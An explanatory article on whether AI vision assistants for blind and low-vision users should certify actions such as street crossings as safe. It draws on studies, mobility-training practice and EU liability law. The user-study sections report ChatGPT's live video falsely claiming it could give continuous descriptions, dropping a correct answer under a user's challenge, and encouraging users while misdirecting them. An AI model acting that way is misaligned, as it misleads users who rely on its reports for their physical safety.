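# When vision assistants should refuse to certify that a physical action is safe

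## What is a vision assistant being asked when someone asks "Is it safe?"

A vision assistant is an AI system that answers questions about photos or live video from a camera. Many of its users are blind or have low vision. Be My Eyes, an app that connects them with sighted volunteers, lists over 750,000 users and now also works on Meta's AI glasses. In December 2024, OpenAI added live video to ChatGPT, which lets people talk with it while the camera runs. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) reports on eight blind or visually impaired people who tried the feature on everyday tasks.

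Many of the questions people ask a vision assistant are about reading something, such as the floor an elevator has reached or the setting on a dial. Others come just before a physical action. *EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pairs first-person videos by blind people with 5,311 questions that blind people asked or that the researchers checked against blind users' needs. About 24% of the questions concern safety. Emilee Schevers, for example, relies on smart glasses to confirm traffic signals before crossing the road (Digital Watch, *AI smart glasses give blind users new independence*).

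A blind person at a kerb might point a phone at the road and ask the assistant, "Can I go?" People asked this long before phones had cameras. *To Cross or Not to Cross* (Sauerburger, 1989) describes a client near the end of orientation and mobility training, in which professionals teach blind people to travel independently. The client wanted to know whether to cross at a particular spot or walk a couple of blocks to the nearest traffic light. Sauerburger realised that the answer depended partly on whether the client could detect vehicles well enough to cross that street.

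The answer to "Can I go?" at a crossing depends on what the signal shows, whether a vehicle is near, whether one will arrive before the person can walk to the other side, and how much risk the person will accept. A photo can show the signal and nearby vehicles if they are in the frame, but it contains very little information about the next few seconds. If someone needs seven seconds to cross, a car travelling at 50 km/h could reach the crossing in that time from about 97 metres away.

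### How the model produces an answer

Most current vision assistants are built around a vision-language model, which *Seeing without Looking* (2026) defines as a model that takes an image and a text question as input and generates a text response. In a common design, an image encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers. A connecting network then converts those lists into the form that a language model uses for tokens, which are words and fragments of words. The language model processes the picture and the question as one sequence.

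The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes P(yₜ | I, Q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given the image I, the question Q and the answer so far, then selects a token and adds it to the answer. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) points out that this choice depends not only on the image but also on the words already produced and on the model's priors, meaning what its training has made likely. The model can compute these probabilities whether the image shows a junction or the inside of a pocket, so a useless image does not stop it from answering. It outputs "I cannot tell" only if training or instructions have made those words likely.

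Live video is also limited by its frame rate. Google's developer platform Firebase specifies one frame per second for video sent to the Gemini Live API, an interface for live conversation with Google's models, and warns that this rules out fast-changing scenes. Our car at 50 km/h moves about 14 metres between frames.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models questions about images in 20 categories, with no image attached, and counted the replies that described visual details without any sign of doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in AI testing, most did it 90% to 100% of the time. A failed upload can likewise leave the user hearing a description of a photo that the model never received. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), when asked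 which of four things was visible in a picture that nobody had sent, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a striped wall, GPT-5 a person's arm and Mistral Medium a building.

These are 2025 models, and the person at the kerb normally does send a picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that Asadi and colleagues only hypothesise that the same mechanism operates when an image is present. More direct evidence comes from Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, who gave eleven open models pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder where a parrot would be usual. They then measured whether each model preferred the answer in the picture or the expected one, and fitted this equation:

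logit P(image wins) = a log τ − bπ + c

Here τ is the clarity of the image, and π is how strongly the model favours the expected answer when it has no image. The weights a and b were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models, meaning that clearer images made those models more likely to follow the image and stronger expectations made them less likely to. The heaviest blur, applied to the image at the size the model receives, cut the share of image-based answers by 20 to 48 percentage points. Three recent commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also followed the image less as its quality fell.

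The two factors explain only 3% to 10% of the variation between items, so the equation cannot predict individual answers. It was also derived from odd pictures rather than pictures of road junctions. It still suggests that models may do badly at the kerb. Xiao and colleagues found that blind people's footage is often tilted, off-centre, out of focus or obstructed, and a model would not expect a van to run a red light.

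### Four kinds of reply

An assistant can answer the person at the kerb in four ways, and each needs different evidence.

| Reply | At the kerb | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Describing | "The walk sign is on." | The sign in the frame shows "walk". |
| Warning | "A car is coming." | At least one car is coming. |
| Certifying | "It is safe." | No vehicle, from any direction, will endanger the person before the far kerb. |
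| Abstaining | "I cannot tell." | The evidence does not settle the question. |

A vision assistant certifies an action when it tells a person that the action is safe, either outright or in words the person will reasonably take that way. Seeing a car approach in one frame is enough to justify a warning, but no number of frames without a car justifies certifying that the road is safe to cross in the same way, because a car may be outside the picture or may not have arrived yet.

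In *EgoBlind*, the annotators' sample answers to "Is it safe to cross the street now?" include a plain "No", a "No" that mentions cars on both sides, and advice to wait because a car is about to pass. One look at the traffic is enough to support any of these answers, but a "Yes" would have needed far more evidence.

The form of the question invites a yes or a no, and some designs build in that kind of answer. In *PAVE*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer blind users' questions in a more useful form, chosen by the question's first word. "Where" and "How" questions get spatial or step-by-step guidance, and "What" questions get factual detail. All other questions, including "Can I go?" and "Is it safe?", get an answer that gives the decision first and keeps the advice consistent with it. This consistency matters because "yes, but wait" doesn't help someone standing at a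 kerb. The training also calls for the model to state its uncertainty when the evidence is inconclusive, because otherwise the format would push it towards certifying or forbidding the action.

### Certifying without the word "safe"

"I see no cars in this picture" describes one image, not the whole road, and it can be true while a bus approaches from outside the frame. But someone who has just asked "Can I go?" expects the reply to address whether to go. They may well hear it as "The road is clear", so the careful wording protects the speaker more than the listener.

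Ordinary questions can produce the same result. "Are there any obstacles" is among the most frequent openings in *EgoBlind*, and a bare "No" gives the user permission to walk. In another example from that dataset, a blind person asks, "Is there a road ahead?" Every model tested answered yes. Xiao and colleagues count that answer as correct about the scene but unhelpful, because there were obstacles in the way and the person needed to move to the right. The user could easily have taken the models' description of the scene as assurance that it was safe to go ahead.

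A system's own rules can also treat "not seen" as "not there". In *Is it safe to cross?*, Hwang, Kwon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V, an early vision model from OpenAI, rate street crossings from −2 to 2. Their labelling rules allowed the top rating, "totally safe", when a moving car was either absent or "not visible", provided that the parallel traffic light was green and other pedestrians were crossing. The pedestrian signal could also be "not visible". Their instructions to the model gave the condition on cars simply as there being no cars. On 55 images, GPT-4V matched the human label 25% of the time from the raw picture and 45% in its best set-up. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, but a newer model that followed the same rules perfectly would still certify crossings as safe because the camera had missed a car.

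An assistant that watches continuously and speaks only when it has something to report can also certify safety by staying silent. For *EgoPro-Bench*, Ran, Ou and colleagues (2026) generated example replies for a blind walker's navigation aid under the instruction to stay silent if the path is "completely clear for at least 5 meters". Their instructions for explaining those replies also allow silence when a scene is unchanged or repetitive, to avoid annoying the user. A walker who hears nothing cannot know whether the path is clear, the hazard from a moment ago is still there, the assistant has missed something, or the phone has died.

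The more reliably an assistant warns of hazards, the stronger its silence is as evidence of safety. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unprompted warnings in videos, most of them filmed by visually impaired people. GPT-5, the strongest model overall, scored 18.9 on obstacles and 8.7 on pedestrian lights. The score combines timing with the correctness of the message, so it is not a simple detection rate, but scores this low make silence weak evidence of a clear path. For the open models, the researchers reduced each frame to a yes-or-no question of whether to warn the user. Even a frame too dark to judge must get one of those answers, and if the answer is "no", the user hears nothing. The benchmark does separately test whether a model reports a blocked or abnormal camera view, which would let the user know not to take silence as a sign of safety.

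Orientation and mobility instructors once taught blind pedestrians that quiet meant the street was clear. In NADTC's *Can I Cross the Street?*, a specialist recalls that the profession began with soldiers blinded in the Second World War, when every vehicle made at least 70 decibels of noise and, in quiet conditions, could be heard more than a block away. Research published in 2008 found that the rule no longer holds in many situations, but it still appears in guidance for AI systems. A sample answer in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) tells a blind walker to cross carefully after the signal's "go" sound or on hearing "no sound of car engines" from the right. Telling the walker to cross certifies that crossing is safe, even though the answer never says so.

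### Three ways to be wrong

A false clear occurs when the assistant says or implies that an action is safe when it is not. A false alarm occurs when the assistant says that an action is unsafe when it is safe. Over-refusal occurs when the assistant abstains even though the evidence is sufficient to answer the question.

| Error | Crossing | Medicine label | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False clear | "You can go," as a van turns into the crossing | "Yes, that is your evening tablet," about a different drug | "The floor is level," one pace from a step down |
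| False alarm | "Stop, a car is coming," about a parked car | "These have expired," a year before the printed date | "Steps ahead," at a painted line on a flat floor |
| Over-refusal | "I cannot tell if the walk sign is on," with the sign sharp and central | "I cannot read the name," with the name in focus | "I cannot tell if there are stairs," with the whole flight in view |

A false clear can injure someone at once, while the other errors more often cost time, independence or trust.

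A vision assistant can give a false clear without misreading a picture. In the *Mirage* experiments, models invented details for missing images, including expiry dates, so a user whose photo of a medicine box failed to upload could still hear a plausible date. On stairs, the more likely fault is omission. *Small yet Assistive* (2026) presents a compact model for low-vision users that picked up 5% of step changes and 66% of moving hazards, a gap the paper attributes mainly to how rarely such scenes appear in the training data. A user who took its descriptions as complete would get a false clear at almost every step change.

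Whether "I cannot tell" is an over-refusal depends on the question as much as on the picture. Suppose the phone at the kerb has a clear view of the walk sign but no view of the road. "I cannot tell" is an over-refusal if the person asks about the sign, but it is the right reply to "Can I go?" In *EgoBlind*, "I do not know" makes up 10.7% of the reference answers, because the image was poor, the camera missed the object or the object had not yet come into view. *EgoBlind* keeps those questions to test whether models decline to answer them.

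### Abstaining is different from refusing

AI systems also decline requests because the answer could do harm, as when someone asks for help to poison a neighbour. In that case the system may have all the information it needs, so a sharper photo would change nothing. A system abstains when it doesn't have enough evidence to answer. If the person at the kerb turns the phone towards the traffic, the system may be able to answer some questions that it couldn't a moment ago. A blanket rule against discussing road crossings differs from both, because it blocks even a question about a legible walk sign.

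Test results can blur this distinction. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from medical images that did not exist, they grouped together three outcomes: replies that pointed out the missing image, refusals to diagnose on safety grounds, and empty replies. This grouping was enough for counting invented diagnoses, which was their purpose, but it cannot show how often the model recognised that the image was missing, which is the ability a blind user depends on.

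### Apps, cars and robots

The same problem arises in three settings, which differ in who acts and whether a person can check the answer. With an assistive app, the user acts and usually cannot check the answer by sight, though hearing, a cane or a guide dog may supply some of the missing evidence. With driver assistance, the car does some of the driving, and the driver can check the road and take over if there is time. A robot acts on its own output, so unless it stops or asks for help, a person may have no chance to check that output before the robot moves.

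## Why do human guides and pedestrian signals avoid saying "safe to cross"?

The rule against telling blind pedestrians that it is safe to cross is older than AI vision assistants. Traffic engineers put it in their advice on talking signals, and a company that connects blind people with sighted describers put it in its terms. Mobility instructors and guide-dog schools also let the pedestrian decide when to cross. Some of their reasons apply more strongly than others to a phone camera at the kerb.

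### The wording of talking signals

Some pedestrian signals in the United States use sound, vibration or speech so that people who cannot see the walk sign know when it is on. Caltrans' *Accessible Pedestrian Signals and Detectors* (2026) is the chapter on these signals in California's version of the 2023 national traffic manual. Its model for a spoken message is "Broadway. Walk sign is on to cross Broadway." Where all vehicles stop while pedestrians cross, the model is "Walk sign is on for all crossings."

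Both messages report what the sign shows. The same guidance recommends against commands such as "Cross Broadway now" and against the words "safe to cross", because the pedestrian is always responsible for checking the traffic. The binding requirement is that any spoken message make clear that the walk interval is in effect and which crossing it applies to.

The equipment that plays the message monitors the signal, not the traffic. A driver turning right on red can enter the crossing while the walk sign is on, and Caltrans lists such turns among the things that make signalled crossings hard for blind people.

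The advice against commands applies only to telling pedestrians to go. When the walk sign is off, a spoken message is optional, but if there is one, it must begin with "wait". A mistaken "wait" usually does far less harm than a mistaken "cross now".

*Speech messages*, part of an older US guide to these signals, advises against commands and "Safe to cross". Its model messages come from 2002 research by Bentzen, Barlow and Franck. It also reports a survey in which engineers generally understood "Howard Street, WALK sign" to mean that the sign was on for people travelling alongside Howard Street, while blind pedestrians and mobility specialists consistently took it to mean that they could cross Howard Street. An engineer could therefore record a message that seemed accurate but sent listeners into moving traffic.

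Not every developer has followed the rule. *A Training Smartphone Application for the Simulation of Outdoor Blind Pedestrian Navigation* describes an app that, when the light turns green, asks the user to cross within 25 seconds. That figure is the time left before the light changes, so it gives no information about approaching vehicles.

### Describers who are not there

Aira connects blind people with trained describers, called agents, through a phone or smart glasses. In August 2017, Janet Ingber reported for the American Foundation for the Blind that agents could mention a green light but could not tell a user when it was safe to cross. Amy Bernal, an Aira vice president, told Ingber that agents serve as "a set of eyes, not as a brain".

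Aira's *Our Terms of Service* (16 August 2021) contains the same rule. This appears to be the current version, and Syracuse University's *What is Aira?* still repeats the rule. Agents may state the colour of the light, describe the layout of the junction and read out the pedestrian signal if they can see it clearly, but they may not say whether it is safe to cross. The ban also covers software, because Aira defines an agent as "an individual or an autonomous bot".

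While the user is crossing an intersection, the agent stays quiet unless the user asks for information, and it keeps any answer short. A blind person in the road is listening for vehicles, and a voice in the ear makes that harder. But the terms include no exception for a car that the agent can see and the user has not heard.

Aira gives two reasons for its caution. Its technology is "not yet refined enough" to supply all the information that safe navigation requires, though better cameras and connections could change that. Its agents are also not present with the user, so they "cannot ever determine the safety of a situation".

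Being remote matters because an agent sees only what the camera faces, but Aira still allows some guidance. Aira says that, under the navigation training it updated in June 2024, fully trained interpreters help users get around obstacles in real time, while those who have not finished the training may only describe the surroundings. A fully trained interpreter may therefore direct someone around a shop display but may not send them across a road. This difference is better explained by how much evidence each action needs, and how bad a mistake would be, than by distance alone.

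The terms also bar agents from saying that a situation is unsafe. The agent's absence from the scene is a weak reason for this rule, because a remote agent who sees a bus heading for the user has enough evidence to warn them. Under the terms, the agent could presumably still describe the bus if asked.

Trained specialists face this problem too. In Australia, orientation and mobility specialists answer some calls through Be My Eyes. Guide Dogs NSW/ACT's *Be My Eyes Safety Guidelines* (16 April 2026) allow them to provide visual information but not to help users make decisions. They will not engage at all while a user is crossing a road, moving on stairs, or getting on or off public transport, because talking could distract the user. They cannot see the area around the user. The app is also anonymous, so they do not know how much the caller can see, whether the caller has a cane, or how well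 the caller travels alone. A vision assistant with no record of its user would lack the same facts, including how long that person takes to cross.

### When a quiet road may not be clear

Mobility instructors have a name for a crossing without a signal or stop sign where a pedestrian cannot detect every vehicle early enough: a Situation of Uncertainty. The test compares two times. Warning time runs from the moment the pedestrian first hears or sees a vehicle until it arrives. Crossing time is how long the pedestrian needs to get out of that vehicle's way. A person can be confident that a quiet road is clear only if

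shortest warning time > crossing time

for traffic from each direction. If a car takes five seconds to arrive after the pedestrian first hears it, and the crossing takes seven, the pedestrian could step off in complete silence and still be in the road when the car gets there.

*What did we learn from sitting in lawnchairs?*, a page of Sauerburger's self-study guide for instructors, reports results from the 2008 research that undermined the old rule about quiet streets. The researchers timed how early people heard vehicles on several approaches. The crossing times below assume people walk at four feet per second.

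| Approach | Average warning | Range | Crossing time | Does quiet mean clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 12.0 s | 7 to 35 s | Almost 4 s (near lane) or 7 s (far lane) | Yes |
| Trees | 12.3 s | 7 to 26 s | Almost 4 s | Yes |
| Hill | 7.6 s | 4 to 20 s | 7 s | No |
| Sharp bend | 5.2 s | 4 to 19 s | 7 s | No |

On the hill, the average warning was longer than the crossing time, but some vehicles gave only four seconds' warning. An assistant that was right about most cars would also fail there, because of the few it got wrong.

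*Crossing Where There Is No Traffic Control* (Sauerburger, 2012) reports that how early people heard a vehicle depended much more on hills, bends and background noise than on the vehicle's speed, which had very little effect. The vehicle's loudness had no relationship with how early people heard it. A hill or bend can also hide a car from a camera.

Years of experience at a crossing do not establish that it is safe to cross. *Situations of Uncertainty . . . does it really matter?* describes Sue Etters, who is totally blind and learned in the 1960s to treat a quiet road as clear. For 15 years, Etters crossed the same two-lane street with a guide dog on her way home from work. In July 2009, she began crossing it with a cane instead, and less than six months later a car hit and almost killed her.

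*Teaching students to recognize and deal with Situations of Uncertainty* (Troisi and Sauerburger, 2022) describes how instructors teach the test. The learner imagines crossing the street and says when they would reach the other side, repeating this until the estimate is right to within about a second. The learner then waits for quiet and reports the first sound that might be a vehicle. Once it has passed, the learner judges whether it gave enough warning. The instructor times each approach with a stopwatch but withholds the result until the learner has answered.

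After several vehicles, the learner asks whether any warning time was shorter than the crossing time or close to it, and whether the times varied widely. If any answer is yes, the crossing is a Situation of Uncertainty. It is also one if the learner lacks data because too few vehicles come or the street never becomes quiet. The judgment applies only to that moment. At a crossing outside Philadelphia where a blind man and his guide dog died in 2010, a later analysis found uncertainty on a Friday afternoon and confidence on a Saturday evening.

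A learner who is uncertain may still decide to cross after considering who has the right of way, how likely an undetected vehicle is, how likely it would be to hit them, and how badly it would injure them. In one lesson, a woman needed 13 seconds to cross, and a car arrived seven seconds after she first heard it. If a vehicle hit her at the speeds on that street, she had a 42% chance of serious injury or death. She decided the risk was unacceptable, and she and her instructor looked at alternatives, which can include getting help, crossing elsewhere or taking a ride.

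The instructor did not make that decision for her, but earlier in the lesson had told her when the road was clear so that they could time her crossing. Instructors do certify a crossing when they are present and have the evidence.

The road may not be clear even when a driver has stopped. Sauerburger describes a blind man and his visually impaired wife crossing three lanes in Wheaton, Maryland, with his guide dog. A car in the second lane stopped for them. Another driver pulled around it without seeing them and killed the couple and the dog. "The car has stopped for you" would have been true, but someone waiting to cross would have taken it to mean that the road was clear.

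### Guide dogs and the one-sided veto

A guide dog's handler decides when to cross, though many people believe the dog does. According to Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture*, the handler listens to the traffic, chooses the moment and gives a verbal cue. The dog can refuse. The Seeing Eye teaches its dogs to ignore a command that would endanger the handler, which it calls "intelligent disobedience" in *Seeing Eye Dogs*.

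Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) explains how handlers maintain this skill. The handler waits at a quiet side road and says "Forward" just before a car pulls in front of them. The dog should disobey, and the handler praises it gently when it does. Too much practice can make a dog "stick" at kerbs even when the road is clear, which is a form of over-refusal, and the school then recommends a break of a few days. Conversely, if a handler habitually steps off the kerb while giving the command, the dog gets no time to judge the traffic, learns that the handler wants instant obedience, and may stop checking.

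The arithmetic shows why a power to stop is safer than a power to approve. Let h be the chance that a handler decides to go at a dangerous moment, and m the chance that the dog then fails to stop them. The team steps into danger with probability

h × m

which can never be greater than h. With invented figures of 5% for h and 40% for m, the dog cuts the risk from 5% to 2%.

Now replace the dog with an assistant that can approve a crossing, and suppose that the person goes if either their own judgement or the assistant favours it. If a is the chance of a false clear at a dangerous moment, and b the chance that the person and the assistant are wrong together, the risk becomes

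h + a − b

which can never be less than h. If both are wrong 5% of the time, independently, the risk rises to about 9.8%. An assistant much better than its user could still reduce the risk, but only if the user followed its "no" as well as its "yes".

A veto also loses its value if the handler treats the dog's obedience as approval. In the first example, if a handler listened less carefully because of the dog and h rose to 15%, the team's risk would be 6%, worse than the handler's 5% alone. The Israel Guide Dog Center's *how does a dog know when to cross the street* encourages this mistake by stating that a dog obeys the command to go only when going is safe. Pilot Dogs is more careful, stating that dogs do not know how dangerous vehicles can be, so "a correct response can never be guaranteed".

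Stopping can also be unsafe. Guide Dogs for the Blind advises handlers who have taken more than a couple of strides into the street to keep going, since turning back may put them in front of a driver who expected them to continue. A mistaken "stop" at the kerb usually only delays the pedestrian, but in the middle of the road it can cause a collision.

### Do these rules mainly protect companies?

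Aira's ban on calling a crossing safe appears in the same document that limits the company's liability. Users accept full responsibility for their own safety and agree to resolve most disputes through individual arbitration. Aira caps its total liability at what the user paid in the previous twelve months. That would be $1,068 for a year of the cheapest plan at its 2017 price of $89 a month, and zero for someone who had paid nothing.

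Liability probably influenced the rule. But a company that cared only about lawsuits would also forbid agents to read out traffic lights, because a mistake about a light can kill someone too. Aira allows it when the agent can see the signal clearly. The measurements from the hill and the bend also don't depend on who is liable for accidents. The ban on saying "unsafe" is harder to justify from the evidence, which makes self-protection a more plausible motive for it.

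Aira's defence is that the user "will always remain the expert and the decision-maker". This is persuasive when the question is how much risk to accept, because two people with the same information may reasonably choose differently, and no photo can show which of them is right. Troisi and Sauerburger likewise expect learners to set different limits.

Autonomy is a weaker reason to withhold facts. *Auditory distance perception in humans* cites a study in which blind participants made riskier crossing judgements than sighted people at a roundabout, especially in heavy traffic. *Time at the curb, not the rate of head scanning* cites other research in which people with low vision who travelled independently judged gaps as accurately as sighted people, and both groups did worse without visual cues. One explanation is that vision loss limits the information people can gather rather than their ability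 to weigh it, although this is unresolved for people with very little sight. If so, respecting a user's decision includes telling them relevant facts, such as that there is a van on the left.

### What EU law does to disclaimers

In Europe, software makers will soon be less able to rely on such terms. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must compensate people injured by their defective products, even if they were not careless. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. This matters for assistive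 apps built on another company's model.

Article 15 of the directive prevents a contract from excluding or limiting this liability towards the injured person, so a cap equal to a year's fees would not reduce a valid claim. Aira's terms already account for such laws by exempting EU residents from the arbitration section and preserving consumer rights that a contract cannot remove.

The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although courts can presume either in some cases. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider how the company presented it and how people would foreseeably use it. A "not a safety device" warning may affect those expectations, but it cannot by itself make a defective product safe. A company that advertises an assistant for walking outdoors and lets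 it answer "Yes, go" would have trouble relying on a disclaimer in its terms. Preventing that answer would reduce the danger and the company's legal risk.

The directive does not cover services as such, so other law would probably cover a human describer's mistake, even where an AI system doing the same job would count as a product. National governments also have to write the rules into their own law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, will not fill the gaps. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) explains that the EU has withdrawn it and that some politicians now want a replacement.

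## What do current vision assistants do when blind users ask about hazards?

Be My AI and ChatGPT's live video both came with warnings not to rely on them for safety. When blind people tried them, the models still described obstacles, read labels and gave directions, and their wrong answers often sounded as confident as their correct ones.

### Rules for users and rules for models

In March 2023, Be My Eyes began testing Be My AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4V to describe users' photos and answer questions about them. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks, describes the trial. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people took part at first. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

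Testers worried that the model could make basic errors, sometimes "with misleading matter-of-fact confidence". One reported that it very confidently listed a menu item that did not exist. Errors became rarer and less serious during the trial, but Be My Eyes still warned users not to rely on the app to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street.

OpenAI's outside testers also found the model unreliable. It recognised some poisonous mushrooms but misidentified drugs such as fentanyl from pictures of their chemical structure. Its answers to the same question about a medical image were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. OpenAI concluded that people should not use the model for high-risk tasks such as identifying dangerous foods.

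The warnings to users depend on what someone will do with an answer, not on how hard the question is for the model. Be My Eyes' *Announcing 'Be My AI'* (2023) suggests using the app to get cooking directions from a popcorn box, read a menu or identify a bus number. Reading the cooking time and reading the allergens on the same box take much the same skill, so there is little reason to expect the model to read one more accurately than the other. A stricter rule for allergens still makes sense because missing one can kill someone, but a warning leaves the user to apply that rule and does not change the model's answer.

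Developers can also build a rule into the model. OpenAI did this for requests to identify people in photos, which GPT-4V refused more than 98% of the time in internal tests. For street crossings, the safeguard the GPT-4V system card describes is the warning from Be My Eyes.

Built-in refusals also have drawbacks. Many testers wanted Be My AI to describe people's faces, and OpenAI was working on ways to allow this without naming anyone. A model that refused every question about streets would withhold useful facts, such as the name on a street sign.

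Aira has a stricter rule for its AI than for its staff. Its undated *Project Astra Trusted Tester Terms of Service* covers a trial in which a human interpreter supervises an AI assistant. The terms state that the trial is not intended for outdoor navigation, although Aira's human agents may describe a junction and read out its signals.

### Invented objects and missing details

For *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 visually impaired people who used Be My AI in daily life. Four had heard it describe things that were not there. It told one woman there was an object behind her, but she found nothing, and a person she asked confirmed that the picture showed nothing there. Another woman knew the room well, so she noticed that the app had invented objects beside her dogs. Neither check would be available on an unfamiliar street with nobody to ask.

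Correct answers could also leave out details a walker needs. One participant complained that the app reported "stairs in front" without mentioning how far away they were, whether they went up or down, or whether there was a railing. A cane or guide dog could provide that information. Another participant found that the app could identify obstacles a short distance away but might miss hazards close by.

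A third participant asked how a blind person could know whether a photo had captured the right obstacle. Six participants said still photos made it hard to gather enough information to navigate. One estimated that stopping to take and check pictures could turn a ten-minute task into a half-hour one.

Sometimes the model could detect a hazard but did not mention it until asked. Xie and colleagues found an exchange on social media in which a user sent Be My AI a photo of eggs in a frying pan. The app described three eggs and a broken yolk. It reported a small piece of shell near the yolk only when the user asked about shells. The model could already detect the shell, so better image recognition would not have fixed the omission. It needed to infer that someone cooking without sight would want to know about the shell.

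The participants did not treat the app as a substitute for their mobility skills. Two said even a human helper could not replace those skills for tasks such as crossing a street.

### Promises that live video did not keep

Live video spares users from stopping to take photos, but it can mislead them in new ways. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* tested ChatGPT's version with six blind people and two with low vision. Four of the nine tasks involved objects: describing a souvenir cup, telling two spice bottles apart, sorting four spray bottles, and finding particular chocolate bars and juices. In the other five, participants looked for an umbrella in a room, stairs or an elevator on a corridor, and a sheltered bench outdoors, and got descriptions of a building's interior and of a place where a driver could pick them up.

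None of the tasks was a road crossing. Two researchers accompanied each participant and stepped in when safety required it, so they could observe bad directions while preventing accidents.

ChatGPT did best when an object stayed still and the relevant label was in view. It correctly told one participant which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa, and it told another to tilt a bar away from the light to reduce glare. A participant with some usable vision found a building's entrance by following ChatGPT's advice to head for a bright area and listening for people coming through the door.

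All eight participants tried to get ChatGPT to describe things continuously, and none succeeded. One asked it to say when it could read the main label on a spice bottle. It said it would, but stayed silent as the participant turned the bottle all the way round. Another asked it to announce obstacles and signs during a walk. Six asked whether it could give live descriptions, and it wrongly told them it could, when it spoke only just after someone had spoken to it.

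A promise like this makes silence more dangerous, because the user expects a warning and may reasonably take silence to mean the path is clear. The broken promise only wasted time in the spice bottle case, but on a pavement the same behaviour could lead a user to believe a blocked path is safe.

The participants adapted by repeating short questions. One asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before finding it. Repeating a question is tedious in a room, and it could be dangerous at a kerb because a blind person needs to hear the traffic there. A car can also appear just after an answer, however often the person asks.

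ChatGPT also abandoned a correct answer when a participant questioned it. The participant held up two bottles of ruby grapefruit spray, and ChatGPT named the scent correctly. When the participant asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, ChatGPT accepted the suggestion. Asked to read the label, it said the scent was definitely peppermint citrus. When the participant asked where "ruby grapefruit" had come from, ChatGPT apologised for misspeaking and thanked the participant for the correction.

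People ask "Are you sure?" to catch mistakes, but here the question led ChatGPT to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The participant concluded that ChatGPT tended to say yes and then change its description of reality to match. Many questions about hazards also suggest the answer the user hopes for, such as "It's clear now, isn't it?" If a model agrees as easily with these, it will wrongly tell the most careful users that the way is clear.

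ChatGPT also gave answers based on typical products rather than the ones in front of the camera. One participant asked about the ingredients in two seasoning bottles, but the side facing the camera did not list them. ChatGPT named typical ingredients and then asked whether the participant could read the label, instead of asking them to turn the bottles. It told another participant that juice typically had 150 to 170 calories per serving, although none of the cartons in the task had more than 100. Guessing from similar products is especially dangerous for someone with an allergy, because the product may contain an allergen that similar products usually don't.

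The same problem affected directions. ChatGPT told a participant facing a wooden door that the elevator should be behind it, then said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It sent another participant towards a staircase that did not exist. It also kept encouraging people with phrases such as "You're doing great! Keep going" when it had misdirected them. One participant worried about hearing "you're almost there" just before stepping off an edge.

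When the video mode opened, ChatGPT displayed a warning not to rely on the feature for live navigation or for decisions that could affect users' health or safety. But the message disappeared quickly, and screen readers, which speak on-screen text aloud, could not read it. Blind users were therefore unlikely to learn of the warning, even though ChatGPT was giving them spoken directions.

The study had eight participants and used an early version of the product, so it cannot show how often these failures occur or whether newer versions still have them. In the study, the model navigated despite a written rule against it.

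### When sighted raters judge what is safe

Larger tests need a way to decide whether an answer is safe, which is difficult. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* first asked blind and low-vision people what they wanted from guidance, then had sighted people rate answers on a larger scale.

Eight blind and low-vision people took part across two rounds. They preferred a short overview followed by details, with directions and distances in metres or steps. They found general warnings such as "watch out for cars" less useful. The models' answers also made them less afraid of moving around, which helps only if the answers are right.

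The researchers then had 25 sighted people score answers from open models, after GPT-4o mini had edited them. The scale for safety ran from 1 to 5:

| Score | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | No safe or doable actions |
| 2 | Doable actions, but none that are safe |
| 3 | Safe actions, but some that a blind person cannot do, such as "watch" or "see" |
| 4 | Common cautions, such as watching out for cars while crossing |
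| 5 | Only safe and doable actions |

This scale can give an answer a lower score for including a caution about cars. That fits the participants' dislike of generic warnings, but readers can't tell from the top score whether an answer prepares someone for traffic.

Raters judged most answers entirely safe and doable, even though the answers often gave wrong directions or distances. One answer told the user to "turn left in the 1 o'clock direction", which is impossible because one o'clock is to the right. Raters gave it 0.83 for safety, 0.58 for direction and 0.42 for distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

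One explanation is that the raters scored safety separately from direction and distance. Whether walking five steps is safe depends on what is five steps away, even if the action itself sounds safe. When GPT-4o mini scored answers for the training data, it was told to judge specifically whether the "action verbs" were safe. The study's high safety scores are not reassuring because, by the study's own account, even one spatial error can put a blind person in danger.

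One answer on the rating screen told a blind person to look both ways before crossing. Sighted people hear that advice so often that they may not notice when it is useless.

The photos were also better than an assistant would usually get. The researchers removed pictures that sighted raters could not make out and kept only those with at least five detectable objects, so the results don't show how the models handle a blurred or badly aimed photo.

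### Safety questions in EgoBlind

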